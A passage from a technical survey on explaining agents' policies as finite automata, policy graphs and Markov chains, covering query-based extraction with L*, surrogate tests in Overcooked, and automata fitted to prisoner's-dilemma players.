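The method was more informative when the starting conditions varied. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, pruning left a machine with four states and two decision points that still got the perfect score of 500. It switches from pushing left to pushing right when the pole's velocity passes a threshold. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, pruning removed only 19 of 249 decision points, so the observations clearly mattered, but the machine was too large to describe briefly. Full merging cut it to 19 states and lowered the score from about 205 to 147. On randomised versions of the Atari games, different episodes used mostly separate sets of states. Danesh and colleagues suggest that either their method was inadequate or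 the networks had stored many separate routines.

### Learning by questioning the network

Recorded play leaves some entries in the table blank, but a researcher who has the network can fill them in by feeding it a history and noting its action. The standard algorithm for this is L\*, published by Dana Angluin in 1987, which learns by asking a teacher two kinds of question. A membership query asks for the output after a particular history (originally, whether a string belongs to a language). An equivalence query proposes a complete automaton, which the teacher either accepts or rejects with a counterexample. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) notes that finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard, whereas L\*, because it can make queries, takes time polynomial in the number of states.

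Suppose a network plays tit for two tats in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, defecting only if the opponent defected in both of the last two rounds. L\* first queries the network at the start, after one cooperation and after one defection. The network cooperates each time, so L\* proposes a one-state machine that always cooperates. The teacher returns two defections as a counterexample, because the network defects after them.

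L\* now adds a column to its table for what happens after one further defection. Two histories belong to the same state if their rows match:

| Opponent's moves so far | Action now | Action after one more D | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | C | C | 1 |
| C | C | C | 1 |
| D | C | D | 2 |
| D, C | C | C | 1 |
| D, D | D | D | 3 |
| D, D, C | C | C | 1 |
| D, D, D | D | D | 3 |

Every extension of a known state now matches some state in the table, so L\* can determine the transitions. From state 2, for instance, C leads to state 1 and D to state 3. The three-state machine is correct, and L\* learned it with 11 different membership queries and one counterexample.

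Running the network on a sequence answers a membership query, but no general method can answer an equivalence query exactly for idealised networks. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) approximates the answer by comparing the automaton that L\* proposes with a second, rougher one, made by dividing the network's memory space into regions. When the two automata classify a sequence differently, the method runs the network on it. If the L\* automaton was wrong, the sequence is a counterexample. If the rough automaton was wrong, the method splits a region and compares again. Every counterexample is checked against the network, so L\* adds states only to reflect real differences in the network's behaviour. However, the two automata can agree without matching the network. In one experiment, the method stopped too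 early and accepted a two-state automaton that was a poor match.

Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from networks that accept or reject strings, not from policies. For networks with up to 500 numbers in each memory layer, trained on random ten-state automata, the extracted automata usually had 10 or 11 states and agreed with the network on at least 99.8 per cent of test strings, including those 1,000 symbols long. An older method that divides every dimension of the memory into equal intervals often produced more than 60,000 states and had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

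The counterexamples also revealed errors that testing had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. The method soon found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. For a policy, the equivalent would be an unusual sequence of opponent moves that causes an unintended response, like the 20-move trigger described earlier. But L\* failed to produce a useful explanation of the email network. After about three minutes, its automaton had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

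### Smaller machines that sometimes do better

Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies*, apply L\* to strategies for partially observable problems. The teacher's strategy comes from Storm, a program that computes strategies from a model of the environment, rather than from a neural network. Because this strategy has a finite description, they can check a proposed automaton against all of it.

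In one small example, a robot starts in a random cell of a two-by-two grid and must reach the bottom-right corner. Its sensor cannot distinguish the two cells on the left, and every move fails half the time. The robot may get the same reading any number of times in a row, so a policy written as a list of histories and actions would never end. A Mealy machine needs only one state, in which the robot goes right on the left-hand reading and down on the top-right reading.

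Two kinds of gap appear in the table that L\* fills in. Some histories can never happen, so the machine may do anything after them. Others can happen, but Storm stopped exploring before it reached them and fell back on a crude default strategy. Bork and colleagues try three ways of handling the second kind. They keep Storm's default, choose at random among the actions that the machine already takes after the same observation, or leave the action open and merge as many states as possible. Each cell below gives the number of states and then the result:

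| Task | Storm | Default kept | Random choice | Most merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway (higher is better) | 4,517; 0.05 | 16; 0.05 | 17; 0.16 | 12; 0.06 |
| Grid with holes (higher is better) | 10; 0.80 | 5; 0.80 | 6; 0.93 | 3; 0.71 |
| Maze (lower is better) | 29; 8.77 | 16; 8.77 | 16; 22.2 | 8; 7.09 |
| Task designed to be hard for Storm (lower is better) | 64; 3,009 | 61; 3,009 | 62; 98 | 1; 98 |

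In the last row, a machine with a single state cut the cost from 3,009 to 98, because a simple rule worked better than Storm's default. The random choice helped in the hallway but more than doubled the cost in the maze. Bork and colleagues suggest running all the versions and keeping the best, which is practical because the learning usually takes under a second. More than half of their machines had fewer than four states. They argue that machines this small are explainable, but they did not test this with readers. The machines that improve on Storm's strategy also no longer describe it faithfully.

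Hudák and colleagues object that Koul and colleagues' codes can produce an exponential number of states and that the method cannot represent random changes of memory. Their network chooses directly among memory states, whose number the designer fixes in advance. On seven single-agent tasks, controllers with three memory states came close to the performance of the networks they copied. In a traffic-routing task, the network averaged −12.56 and the controller −12.71. In a drone task, the network's probability of success was 0.61 and the controller's was 0.58.

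Even with three states, the controller for one of these tasks, an evasion problem, is so large that a person could do little more than look up single entries. The task has about 158,000 possible observations, and the controller has an entry for each combination of memory state and observation, or roughly 474,000 in all.

Extraction lost performance on harder tasks. When one controller had to work in many versions of an obstacle-avoidance task, the performance gap between it and the original network widened as the network improved. The gap disappeared when Hudák and colleagues let the same extraction network use continuous memory. The limit on memory had therefore caused the loss, and training the same small controller for longer would not have removed it.

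### Policies trained alongside other learners

All these policies were trained in environments without other learning agents. Little or no published work seems to extract automata from policies trained together by MARL. Milani and colleagues limited their 2022 survey to single-agent techniques, and listed only three papers that convert recurrent policies into readable form.

The closest recent work on games is Crayton's *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026). Crayton gave a language model the 1,218 weights of small recurrent networks that play repeated two-action games, and asked it for the state machine. In 62 of 66 replies, the machine matched the network on every sequence of up to ten opponent moves, though a check of that length would miss the 20-move trigger. One failed reply gave 36 states for a network that needed two. A simpler search recovered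 all eight machines in a test by querying the network's behaviour 256 times, so a language model is not necessary for networks this small.

Crayton either built the networks from known automata or trained them to imitate such automata, so there was always a small automaton to find. A policy that learned from reward against other learning agents might have no small equivalent automaton.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study recurrent policies for cooperating teams but avoid automata. They argue that the computation needed to divide up the memory grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. They sample memory states that can arise when the trained policies act, estimate how often each agent would then choose an undesired action, and use the highest estimate for any agent as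 the team's. This gives a probability of failure but doesn't describe the strategy. *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) avoids extraction by giving each agent a finite memory with an update rule chosen beforehand and searching for a Nash equilibrium among policies that use it.

An extracted machine fits the situations that particular partners produced. Two tit-for-tat networks that play only each other never defect, so extraction from their records gives a one-state machine that always cooperates. L\* could query the networks' responses to a defection. But if a network rarely encountered defection in training, its response may be an arbitrary result of its weights rather than learned behavior. The machine would represent that response correctly, but a reader could mistake it for a deliberate threat.

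The discretiser also depends on the partners. An autoencoder trained on one partner's behaviour must assign some code to a new partner's behaviour, and that code may stand for a quite different situation. The missed fire button in Breakout came from a rare event in a fixed game, but a new partner could make unfamiliar events common.

The Atari results also suggest that recorded play may not show whether a network is responding to the other player or has memorised its moves. Two deterministic policies in a deterministic game play the same match every time, so memorised moves would look like responses. Researchers could distinguish the two by recording play with varied partners and adding random moves, but the table would grow with every new partner. If the agents keep learning, the extracted automaton also goes out of date.

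Small errors can change a partner's behaviour greatly, so a fidelity score that would be excellent in Pong could be too low to sustain cooperation. Suppose a machine matches a cooperative network's choice in 99 per cent of rounds, with independent errors, and its partner plays grim trigger. The chance of at least one mistaken defection in 200 rounds is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87 per cent, and after the first one the partner never cooperates again.

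### A stand-in for the network or a replacement

Even an automaton that matches a network's behavior perfectly may not explain much about how the network works. Koul and colleagues raised a similar objection to earlier extraction methods, calling the automata they produced "only a proxy" for the network. Their own method inserts the discrete codes into the network itself. This brings the automaton closer to the network's memory, but the Breakout network's score fell to little more than half its previous level after the change, and merging the states takes the automaton further from the original network.

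Some of the networks in Crayton's experiment implemented the same machines with their hidden units reordered and rescaled and extra units added. The language model correctly recovered the same machines from them, since their behaviour had not changed. A reader therefore cannot tell from the machine which of these networks produced it. The language model was less successful at repairing networks. When Crayton altered one output of a network, the repair required changing two weights, but the language model succeeded in only 4 of 18 replies and typically changed just one weight.

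Another reply is to deploy the extracted controller instead of the network, so that a mismatch between them matters only if it lowers reward. The loss was very small in Hudák and colleagues' traffic task, but it would be nearly half the score in Breakout. Someone investigating why the original network caused an accident would also still have to study that network.

With several agents, calculating the controller's exact reward requires a model of the partners as well as the environment. If the partners are automata, the calculation can include their states, although each additional agent multiplies the number of joint states. If they are recurrent networks, engineers have to estimate the reward by simulation. If the partners are still learning, they will adapt to the new controller, so its reward may change even though its table stays the same.

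## Automata built from watching agents act

Extraction requires a network that researchers can run and query. A company whose delivery robots share a pavement with a competitor's robots usually has no access to the competitor's networks, and a person can't be copied and run. An observer may still have a record of what the agent did in each situation. Several methods build a readable model from such a record alone, without knowing the agent's network, reward or training.

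### Counting what an agent does

The simplest of these models is the policy graph. Hayes and Shah developed it in 2017 to explain robot controllers, and Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, adapted it to agents that work together. Building one takes four steps:

1. Record many episodes of play, storing each situation and the action that the agent took in it.
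2. Translate every situation into a short list of predicates, such as "the agent is holding a dish". This is the discretiser's job, and a person usually chooses the predicates.
3. Make one node for each distinct list.
4. For each node $s$, count how often the agent took each action $a$ and which node $s'$ came next, and divide by the number of visits to $s$.

In symbols, with $N$ for the counts,

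$$P(a, s' \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s)} = P(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a).$$

The factor $P(a \mid s)$ describes the agent. The factor $P(s' \mid s, a)$ describes how everything else responded, including any other agents.

Domènech i Vila and colleagues used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small grid kitchen. The cooks have to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it with a dish and take it to a serving area. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, interact with whatever is in front of it, or stay still. Both cooks receive the same reward whoever does the work: 3 points for putting an onion in a pot or picking up a dish, 5 for collecting a soup and 20 for serving it. The researchers trained neural policies for five kitchens and recorded 1,500 episodes in each.

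Their discretiser has ten predicates. Four of them give what the agent is holding, what its partner is holding, the state of the pot and the partner's compass direction. The other six each give the first step of the quickest route to a target. For example, "Onions: left" means that the quickest route to the onions begins with a step to the left, even if the onions are somewhere else. The discretiser therefore does some of the planning before the graph is used, so the graph does not show how the network finds its way around the kitchen.

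In one node from the published example, the agent is holding a dish and facing the onions, and a finished soup is to its right. The agent moved right on 80 per cent of the recorded visits to this node. On the other 20 per cent it tried to pick up an onion, which is pointless with its hands full.

The predicates allow 37,324,800 combinations, but the graphs had between 202 and 8,566 nodes, because most combinations never came up.

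A policy graph differs from a policy automaton in that its nodes represent situations in the world rather than what the agent remembers. As a policy, it is a Mealy machine with a single internal state. It reads the current predicates and picks an action at random, using the recorded proportions as probabilities. It has memory only if one of the predicates describes the past.

A program can answer simple questions from the graph. When Domènech i Vila and colleagues asked what an agent would do while holding a soup in front of the serving area, the answer was that it would interact, with a probability of 94 per cent. Asking when the agent interacts was less helpful, since the program returned 159 situations. To explain why the agent did not move up in a given situation, the program finds similar situations in which the agent usually does move up and lists the predicates that differ. In the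 published example, the researchers found the reason for the agent's choice unclear.

### Letting the graph play

One way to test the graph is to build a surrogate agent that follows it. At each step, the surrogate translates the situation into predicates, finds the matching node and uses the graph to choose an action. Domènech i Vila and colleagues built a sampling surrogate, which draws its action from the recorded probabilities, and a greedy surrogate, which always takes the most common action. If the graph has no matching node, the surrogate uses one that differs in a single predicate, and if no such node exists, it acts at random.

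Over 500 test episodes, the greedy surrogates consistently outscored the original networks in two kitchens, where the networks averaged 387.87 and 757.71 points. In a kitchen with narrow corridors, the networks averaged 266.01 points. The greedy surrogates failed there, but the sampling surrogates scored almost as well as the networks.

It is a bad sign when a surrogate outscores the agent it is supposed to explain. The greedy surrogate never tries to pick up onions when its hands are full, which may save it time, but the original agent does so in a fifth of its visits to that node. Domènech i Vila and colleagues recommend the sampling version for explanations.

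Similar scores do not prove similar behaviour either. The researchers also describe an earlier test on the pole-balancing task CartPole, in which the network succeeded in 78.65 per cent of episodes and its surrogate in 78.16 per cent. Yet the correlation between their average cart movements was only 0.26, and for the motion of the pole it was 0.55.

### A graph that leaves out the partner

In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) tested how much information about the other cook a graph of one cook needs. They built four graphs for each agent. The smallest used only predicates about the agent's own situation. The others added what the partner was holding, where the partner was, or both.

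The researchers studied two kinds of network pairs. In one, both networks learned together. In the other, one network imitated recorded human play, and the second, which they call the human-collaborating agent, learned to work with it through reinforcement learning.

The kitchen called Random 0 forces the cooks to cooperate. A counter divides it, and the cook on the left has to pass onions and dishes across to the cook on the right, who has the pots and the serving area. In the kitchen called Simple, both cooks can reach everything but tend to get in each other's way. The table gives the average change in reward when a surrogate replaced one member of the pair:

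| Kitchen and agent | Original score | Own situation only | Plus partner's item | Plus partner's location | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, trained together | 387.87 | −19.39 | −15.51 | −7.76 | −3.88 |
| Simple, human-collaborating | 251.26 | −60.96 | −34.66 | −25.26 | −7.36 |
| Random 0, trained together | 395.01 | −19.75 | −15.80 | −11.85 | −19.75 |
| Random 0, human-collaborating | 107.99 | −107.99 | −107.99 | +0.61 | +8.61 |

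Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues define this quantity as the original's reward minus the surrogate's, which would make a loss positive, but their table prints losses as negative numbers. Under the formula, −107.99 would mean that the surrogate had exactly doubled the original's score. A loss of all 107.99 points is far more plausible, so the figures above follow the printed signs.

In Random 0, the surrogate of the human-collaborating agent earned nothing when its graph omitted the partner's location, and roughly matched the original once the graph included it. Information about what the partner was holding made no difference there, though it helped in Simple. If an agent's choices depend on other agents, a model of it has to include the facts about them that affect those choices.

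The exception is the pair that trained together in Random 0, whose surrogate lost only 3 to 5 per cent of the reward whichever predicates it had. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues do not explain the contrast. Perhaps two networks that learn together settle into a routine in which each cook can tell from its own surroundings what the other is doing, while an imitator of people is less regular. The result is also hard to reconcile with Domènech i Vila and colleagues' statement, apparently about the same trained agents, that surrogates in Random 0 need the partner's location to do well. Their statement also covers greedy surrogates, one of which spent 30.6 per cent of its steps in situations missing from its graph, so the greedy version may account for part of the difference.

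Adding the partner makes the graph larger. One partner with five items and eight directions multiplies the number of possible situations by 40, and three such partners would multiply it by 64,000. Most of these situations would never occur, but the recorded play would still be spread over more nodes, so each probability would be estimated from fewer visits. Important situations are often rare, which makes the shortage worse.

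The surrogate test is also not very informative about an agent that contributes little to the score. In a third kitchen, the imitator of human play did all the work and the human-collaborating agent behaved more or less at random. Replacing that agent with a surrogate lowered the pair's score of 102.12 by at most 13.72 points. Surrogates of an agent that acted completely at random came within a point of its score in every kitchen for which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give figures, because it had no strategy to reproduce.

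The missing partner in Random 0 was at least detectable from the reward, but statistical measures of fit can be misleading. Domènech i Vila and colleagues calculated how probable the original agents' play was under each graph, and the graph with the fewest predicates scored best in all five kitchens. A coarse graph has fewer possible next situations, so predicting them is easier.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use a traffic light to show how a graph can leave less uncertainty about an agent's actions and still fail to capture the one that earns the reward. The light is red 45 per cent of the time, yellow 50 per cent and green 5 per cent. The agent earns a reward for going up on green and a penalty for going up on red. It always goes up on green and left on yellow, and on red it picks left, down or right at random. Suppose the discretiser can distinguish only one colour from the others. If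 it distinguishes green, the surrogate goes up on every green light and at no other time. If it distinguishes red, green and yellow share a node in which the agent went up in $5/55$ of cases, so the surrogate goes up at only one green light in eleven. By the researchers' measure, average uncertainty about the next action is nevertheless lower in the second graph, because it separates the random behaviour on red from the rest, and green lights are too rare to affect the average much.

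### Moore machines fitted to people

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a policy graph would need a predicate for everything a player might remember. An observer can instead fit an automaton whose internal states stand for the player's unseen memory. *Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models* (Nay and Gilligan, 2016) fits such automata to 135,388 decisions by people playing for real money in laboratory experiments.

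Nay and Gilligan's method starts with 175 random Moore machines, which take as input what both players did in the previous round. It scores each machine by the share of human decisions it predicts, then breeds new machines from the better ones. Nay and Gilligan held back a fifth of the data, and the best two-state machine predicted 82 per cent of those decisions. Tit for tat predicted 77 per cent and grim trigger 72 per cent. Sixteen other strategies from the literature scored between 46 and 77 per cent.

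The winning machine cooperates in the first round, and after that only if both players cooperated in the previous round. If the machine played on its own, this would be identical to grim trigger. Once either player defects, the machine defects in the next round, and its own defection then makes it defect in every later round.

The machine predicts people better than grim trigger does because people did not follow either rule exactly. They sometimes cooperated when the machine would have defected. If the other player cooperated too, the machine predicts renewed cooperation, while grim trigger predicts defection forever. The 82 per cent therefore comes from predicting one decision at a time, given what the people had just done. Used as a surrogate agent, the machine would never return to cooperation after a defection, although real players sometimes did.

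A single machine also models hundreds of people. The accuracy figure doesn't show whether they all followed something like this rule or several different rules that agree most of the time.

Nay and Gilligan also fitted machines to records of whether countries that share rivers cooperated over water. A two-state machine reproduced 73 per cent of the decisions, a three-state machine 78 per cent and a four-state machine 82 per cent, though here there were too few data to hold any back for testing. Nay and Gilligan found the four-state machine too complex to interpret by eye, so they did not draw it.

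### Programs written from twenty steps of play

Counting and breeding both need a lot of data. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) try to model an agent after watching it for about 20 steps. They assume that much everyday behaviour follows a script, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing, and that an observer can predict it without working out what the person believes or wants. Their method, ROTE, has a language model write short Python programs that would explain the agent's actions. ROTE prompts the model for something like a finite-state machine, but the code can take any form.

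ROTE writes 30 candidate programs and weights them by how well they fit. A program $\lambda$ that has seen the history $h$ gets the weight

$$p(\lambda \mid h) \propto p(\lambda)\prod_i p(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda),$$

where $p(\lambda)$ is the probability that the language model gave to the program's text, $o_i$ is an observation and $a_i$ the action that followed. The program's own choice of action gets probability $1-\epsilon$, and the other actions share $\epsilon$ equally, which allows for occasional slips. Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and there are six actions. Each correct prediction contributes a factor of 0.9 and each wrong one a factor of 0.02. A program that explains 18 of 20 moves then outweighs an equally plausible one that explains 15 by $45^3$, or about 91,000 to 1. ROTE replaces programs that explain almost nothing, and the rest vote on the next action according to their weights.

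In one test, Jha and colleagues wrote ten state machines to act in Construction, a grid world with walls and coloured blocks. Each machine followed a script, such as "patrol the walls clockwise" or "carry a green block to a corner". The researchers also asked ten people to act out the same scripts. A third set of data came from Partnr, a household simulator where language-model agents did chores. The task there was to predict which of 19 tools an agent would use next.

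ROTE had three competitors. One was a neural network trained to copy recorded behaviour. Another, AutoToM, uses a language model to suggest beliefs and goals and then works out which actions they would lead to. The third simply asked a language model for the next action. These are the best accuracies for the methods that use language models, across the models and settings tried:

| Behaviour to predict | ROTE | Asking directly | AutoToM | Guessing evenly |
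|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, next ten actions | 52% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
| People, next ten actions | 33% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Household agents, next tool | 54% | 33% | 5% | 5% |

ROTE also beat the copying network in all three tests. Programs inferred in one grid were somewhat less accurate in a different one, but still predicted better there than the competing methods. Once the programs exist, running them for another ten steps takes very little computation, whereas the other methods that use language models must generate new text for every prediction.

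Jha and colleagues describe ROTE as matching human accuracy at predicting people's next actions. They compared it with 25 people, who first watched three extra recordings of the same agent. People were clearly better at predicting some scripts, including the clockwise patrol and moving all the pink blocks to a corner, while ROTE was better at predicting repetitive ones such as going up and down. Over ten steps, ROTE predicted two in three human actions incorrectly.

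The results do not settle whether state machines are the right form. Jha and colleagues compared loosely structured code with a strict version, in which the language model first lists the states and transitions and then writes code to match. For scripted agents in Construction, the strict version made little difference. In Partnr, it reduced accuracy from 54 to 44 per cent with one language model, and Jha and colleagues conclude that strict state machines suit goal-directed agents badly. But with another language model, the strict version was more accurate, at 51 per cent against 44, each with a standard error of about 7 points.

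A readable program can still be a wrong explanation. One program in the paper has three states, called idle, move and interact, and its move state picks a random unblocked direction. None of the ten scripts works like that. A written summary of another agent describes its patrolling as random exploration. Under the strict version, the language model sometimes added states for things the agent couldn't do, such as charging. The weights favour programs that fit better than the other candidates, but all 30 may be wrong.

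### Markov chains for a language-model agent

Agents built on language models act by typing commands and observe pages of text, so almost no two steps are identical. To discretise these steps, *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model. The model reads all the runs, proposes categories for actions and observations, and merges categories that mean the same thing. It then labels every step with an action category and an observation category.

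An automata-learning algorithm called Alergia turns the labelled runs into a Markov chain. It arranges the runs as a tree, in which runs with the same opening share a branch. Then it merges nodes with similar continuations and calculates the probability of each transition. Unlike a policy graph, the chain can keep two steps with the same label as separate states if different things tend to follow them, so it can capture some of the history that affects what the agent does next.

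In a proof of concept, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues applied the method to one agent that carries out security tests on practice computers. They recorded 20 runs on each of 12 tasks, with at most 20 steps per run, and learned a separate chain for each task. In one chain, the agent acted immediately after finding the information it needed in only 30 per cent of cases, and otherwise kept looking around. A single successful run would not have revealed how common this was. The chain does not explain the delay, and the researchers write that they do not know exactly why it happens.

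The chains can be large relative to the data used to learn them. One had 57 states, learned from at most 400 steps, or about seven per state. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues cut it to seven states by keeping only the shortest routes to success. They reduced a 41-state chain to seven by dropping the less likely transitions and merging states that lead back to one another, but the merging hid a step that mattered for success inside a block that was mostly exploration.

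They also used the chains to coach smaller language models on the same tasks. With advice based on the current position in the chain, one model's successes rose from 1 in 60 attempts to 23. Another model's rose from 3 to 17, but fell to 1 when it instead received a list of the most common steps at the start. The chains evidently contain useful information about how to do the tasks, but this doesn't show that they describe the original agent accurately, just as a surrogate's high score does not make it faithful. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues have not yet tried the method in other fields or tested whether users understand the chains.

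### What never happened and what the labels hide

A record of an agent's play doesn't show how it would respond to a situation that never arose. Nay and Gilligan measured this effect by simulating players who used tit for tat or grim trigger and trying to recover their strategies from 4,000 rounds of play. They could in principle recover six entries of each machine from play: two actions and four transitions. When neither player made mistakes, most of the recovered machines had at least two of the six wrong, because 4,000 rounds of unbroken cooperation provide little more information than a single round. When both players made random mistakes in 2.5 to 32.5 per cent of rounds, every recovered machine was correct.

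So more data of the same kind may not help, but a less predictable partner would. An outside observer of another company's agents cannot supply such a partner and has to wait for something unusual to happen.

Even varied play can miss rare events. If an agent has a 5 per cent chance per run of doing something drastic, 20 runs will contain no example of it about 36 per cent of the time. In Overcooked, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built their graphs from 1,500 episodes, but in a further run the human-collaborating agent still reached a situation missing from its graph. It was holding a soup next to the serving area, with an onion on the counter in front of it, and it kept turning and grabbing at the onion instead of serving. The graph could not explain this behaviour, although this was when someone would have wanted an explanation.

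The discretiser causes a different kind of error, which observing more play cannot correct. Suppose an agent plays tit for two tats, defecting only after two defections in a row, against an opponent who defects at random half the time. If the only predicate is the opponent's last move, the policy graph has two nodes after the first round. It shows the agent always cooperating after the opponent cooperates and defecting half the time after the opponent defects, because half of those defections follow another one. A reader would conclude that the agent retaliates at random, when it actually follows a fixed rule and never retaliates after only one defection.

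The surrogate would make the same mistake in play. Against an opponent who defects once in a long run of cooperation, it would retaliate half the time, and against one who always defects, it would cooperate in about half the rounds. Adding a predicate for the move before last would fix the graph, but an observer couldn't tell from the graph's probabilities that a predicate is missing, since an agent choosing at random could produce the same ones. The observer would need the original recordings to check whether the agent's choices at a node depend on what came before it.

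## Reading an agent's intent from an automaton

Asking what an agent is trying to do can mean asking what it will do under given conditions, which goal its behaviour serves, or what aim, if any, it represents internally. A reader can answer the first question by looking up the relevant transition in the policy automaton, for example to see whether a delivery robot will stop when another robot blocks the pavement. The automaton also provides evidence about the goal, but a reader has to combine it with knowledge of the environment and the other agents. It does not establish what the agent represents internally, because very different mechanisms can produce the same automaton.

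### Two machines as one system

When agents interact, even predicting behaviour means reading their machines together. Suppose tit for tat plays grim trigger, which never forgives a defection. Each has a cooperating state and a defecting state, so the pair has four joint states:

| Tit for tat's state | Grim trigger's state | Next state of tit for tat | Next state of grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
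| Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |

Both machines start by cooperating and continue to do so, so they can't reach mutual defection unless one makes a mistake. If tit for tat defects once by accident, grim trigger moves to its defecting state. Tit for tat cooperates for one more round, because grim trigger had just cooperated, and then both defect for good. If grim trigger makes the mistake instead, tit for tat retaliates, which moves grim trigger to its defecting state, and the pair reaches mutual defection one round later than in the first case. No further mistake can restore lasting cooperation, because grim trigger can't leave its defecting state. If each player makes a mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, fewer than 2 per cent of 200-round matches avoid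 this outcome.

A player's behavior depends as much on its partner as on its own automaton. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the two then take turns defecting, and each earns 2.5 points a round on average, compared with 1 for mutual defection. Someone who saw only these later rounds might conclude that each player was trying to exploit the other, but neither automaton ever defects first on purpose.

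*Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) presents a related, automated analysis from formal verification. It covers games in which players take turns to move along a graph. The method takes a Mealy machine that describes every player's strategy, together with each player's objective, and checks whether any player could do better by deviating. It follows two plays in parallel, one in which everyone obeys the machine and one in which a single player departs from it. The check takes polynomial time for four of the five kinds of objective studied.

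This check takes the objectives as input, so it can rule out a proposed goal but cannot produce one. For example, if two grim-trigger players each care only about their own long-run average payoff, neither can gain by abandoning steady cooperation. The same is true if each cares about the pair's total, so both goals fit everything that happens in error-free play.

The two goals lead to different choices once both machines are in their defecting states. A player who cares about its own average payoff should keep defecting, because the opponent will never cooperate again. Cooperating is better for the players' total payoff, since 0 and 5 add up to more than 1 and 1. Grim trigger defects. Ordinary play never reaches this situation, but the defection still counts against concern for the total if one assumes that players would act sensibly there.

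### One mistake, three partners

Reading intent from a trained machine takes more tracing. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, used an evolutionary algorithm to train three machines to take over a simulated population. Every player plays the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against every other. The simulation then copies one player, chosen with probability proportional to its total score, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. This process repeats until only one strategy is left. In training, half the population were copies of the machine and the other half were copies of an opponent drawn from a set of 150.

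In a blog post, Glynatsi (2017), in *Representing Evolved Sophisticated strategies using Tikz*, published the full transition table of the smallest machine, which has eight states. Two of them are unreachable. These are the other six, with the machine's next move and next state:

| Current state | If the opponent cooperated | If the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | cooperate, stay in 1 | cooperate, go to 4 |
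| 2 | defect, go to 6 | cooperate, go to 1 |
| 4 | defect, go to 5 | defect, go to 7 |
| 5 | cooperate, go to 4 | defect, go to 2 |
| 6 | cooperate, go to 7 | defect, go to 4 |
| 7 | defect, stay in 7 | defect, stay in 7 |

The machine cooperates in the first round and continues as long as its opponent does. Two defections in a row, starting from state 1, send it to state 7, where it defects for the rest of the match. The response to a single accidental defection is harder to see, because it depends on who made it. Here are the moves from the round of the accident onwards:

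| Partner who slips | Partner's moves | Machine's moves | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the machine | D C C C D D C | C C D C D D C | Both cooperate for good |
| Tit for tat | D C C D C D D | C C D C D D D | Both defect for good |
| A player who otherwise always cooperates | D C C C C C C | C C D C D C D | The machine defects every other round |

Knight and colleagues mention that this machine runs through various cycles and tolerates only a few defections before defecting for the rest of the match. Its transitions also show that, after one mistake, two copies of it return to cooperating within six rounds, while an unconditional cooperator remains at a disadvantage until the match ends.

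The table doesn't show whether the routine's purpose is to repair cooperation between copies, because it would look the same if the routine were a lucky by-product of the search. The training setup gives some reason to think repair is the purpose. The researchers trained this machine with a 1 per cent rate of random errors, so two copies would make about four errors in 200 rounds, and a way to recover would have been useful.

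### Machines that recognise their own kind

The other two machines in the study have 16 states each and begin with what Knight and colleagues call a handshake, an opening that lets a strategy identify its own type. One machine cooperates twice and then defects. If the opponent does the same, both cooperate from the fourth round on, although the machine retaliates if the opponent later defects. The other machine, when playing a copy of itself, cooperates once and defects twice before settling into cooperation. Over 200 rounds, two copies of the same machine each lose 2 and 4 points respectively to these openings, out of a possible 600. The handshakes emerged in fewer than 50 generations of training, without being programmed.

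*Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the study, explains why these openings make sense. A handshake has to contain a defection, since many strategies cooperate for as long as their opponents do and would pass any test made up only of cooperation. Every defection lowers a strategy's score, so training favours handshakes with few defections. Defecting in the first round is also risky, because some strategies retaliate especially hard against it.

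Records of play could mislead an observer. When two copies of the first machine play each other, the only oddity is a joint defection in the third round, which looks like an error. Against other strategies, the machine looks hostile. Only one other strategy in the study established cooperation with it, and that took about 20 rounds. The transitions explain both patterns, because the opponent's opening moves determine whether the machine enters its cooperating state or states in which it defects.

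Readers can use a related calculation to decide whether to look for such a branch. In *Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Gaffney, Harper and Knight (2019) use a machine's transitions to compute its memory depth, the number of past rounds it needs to choose its next move. Tit for tat has a memory depth of one, and tit for two tats has a depth of two. A strategy whose later play depends on a handshake has infinite memory depth, because the opening moves affect its choices however long the match lasts.

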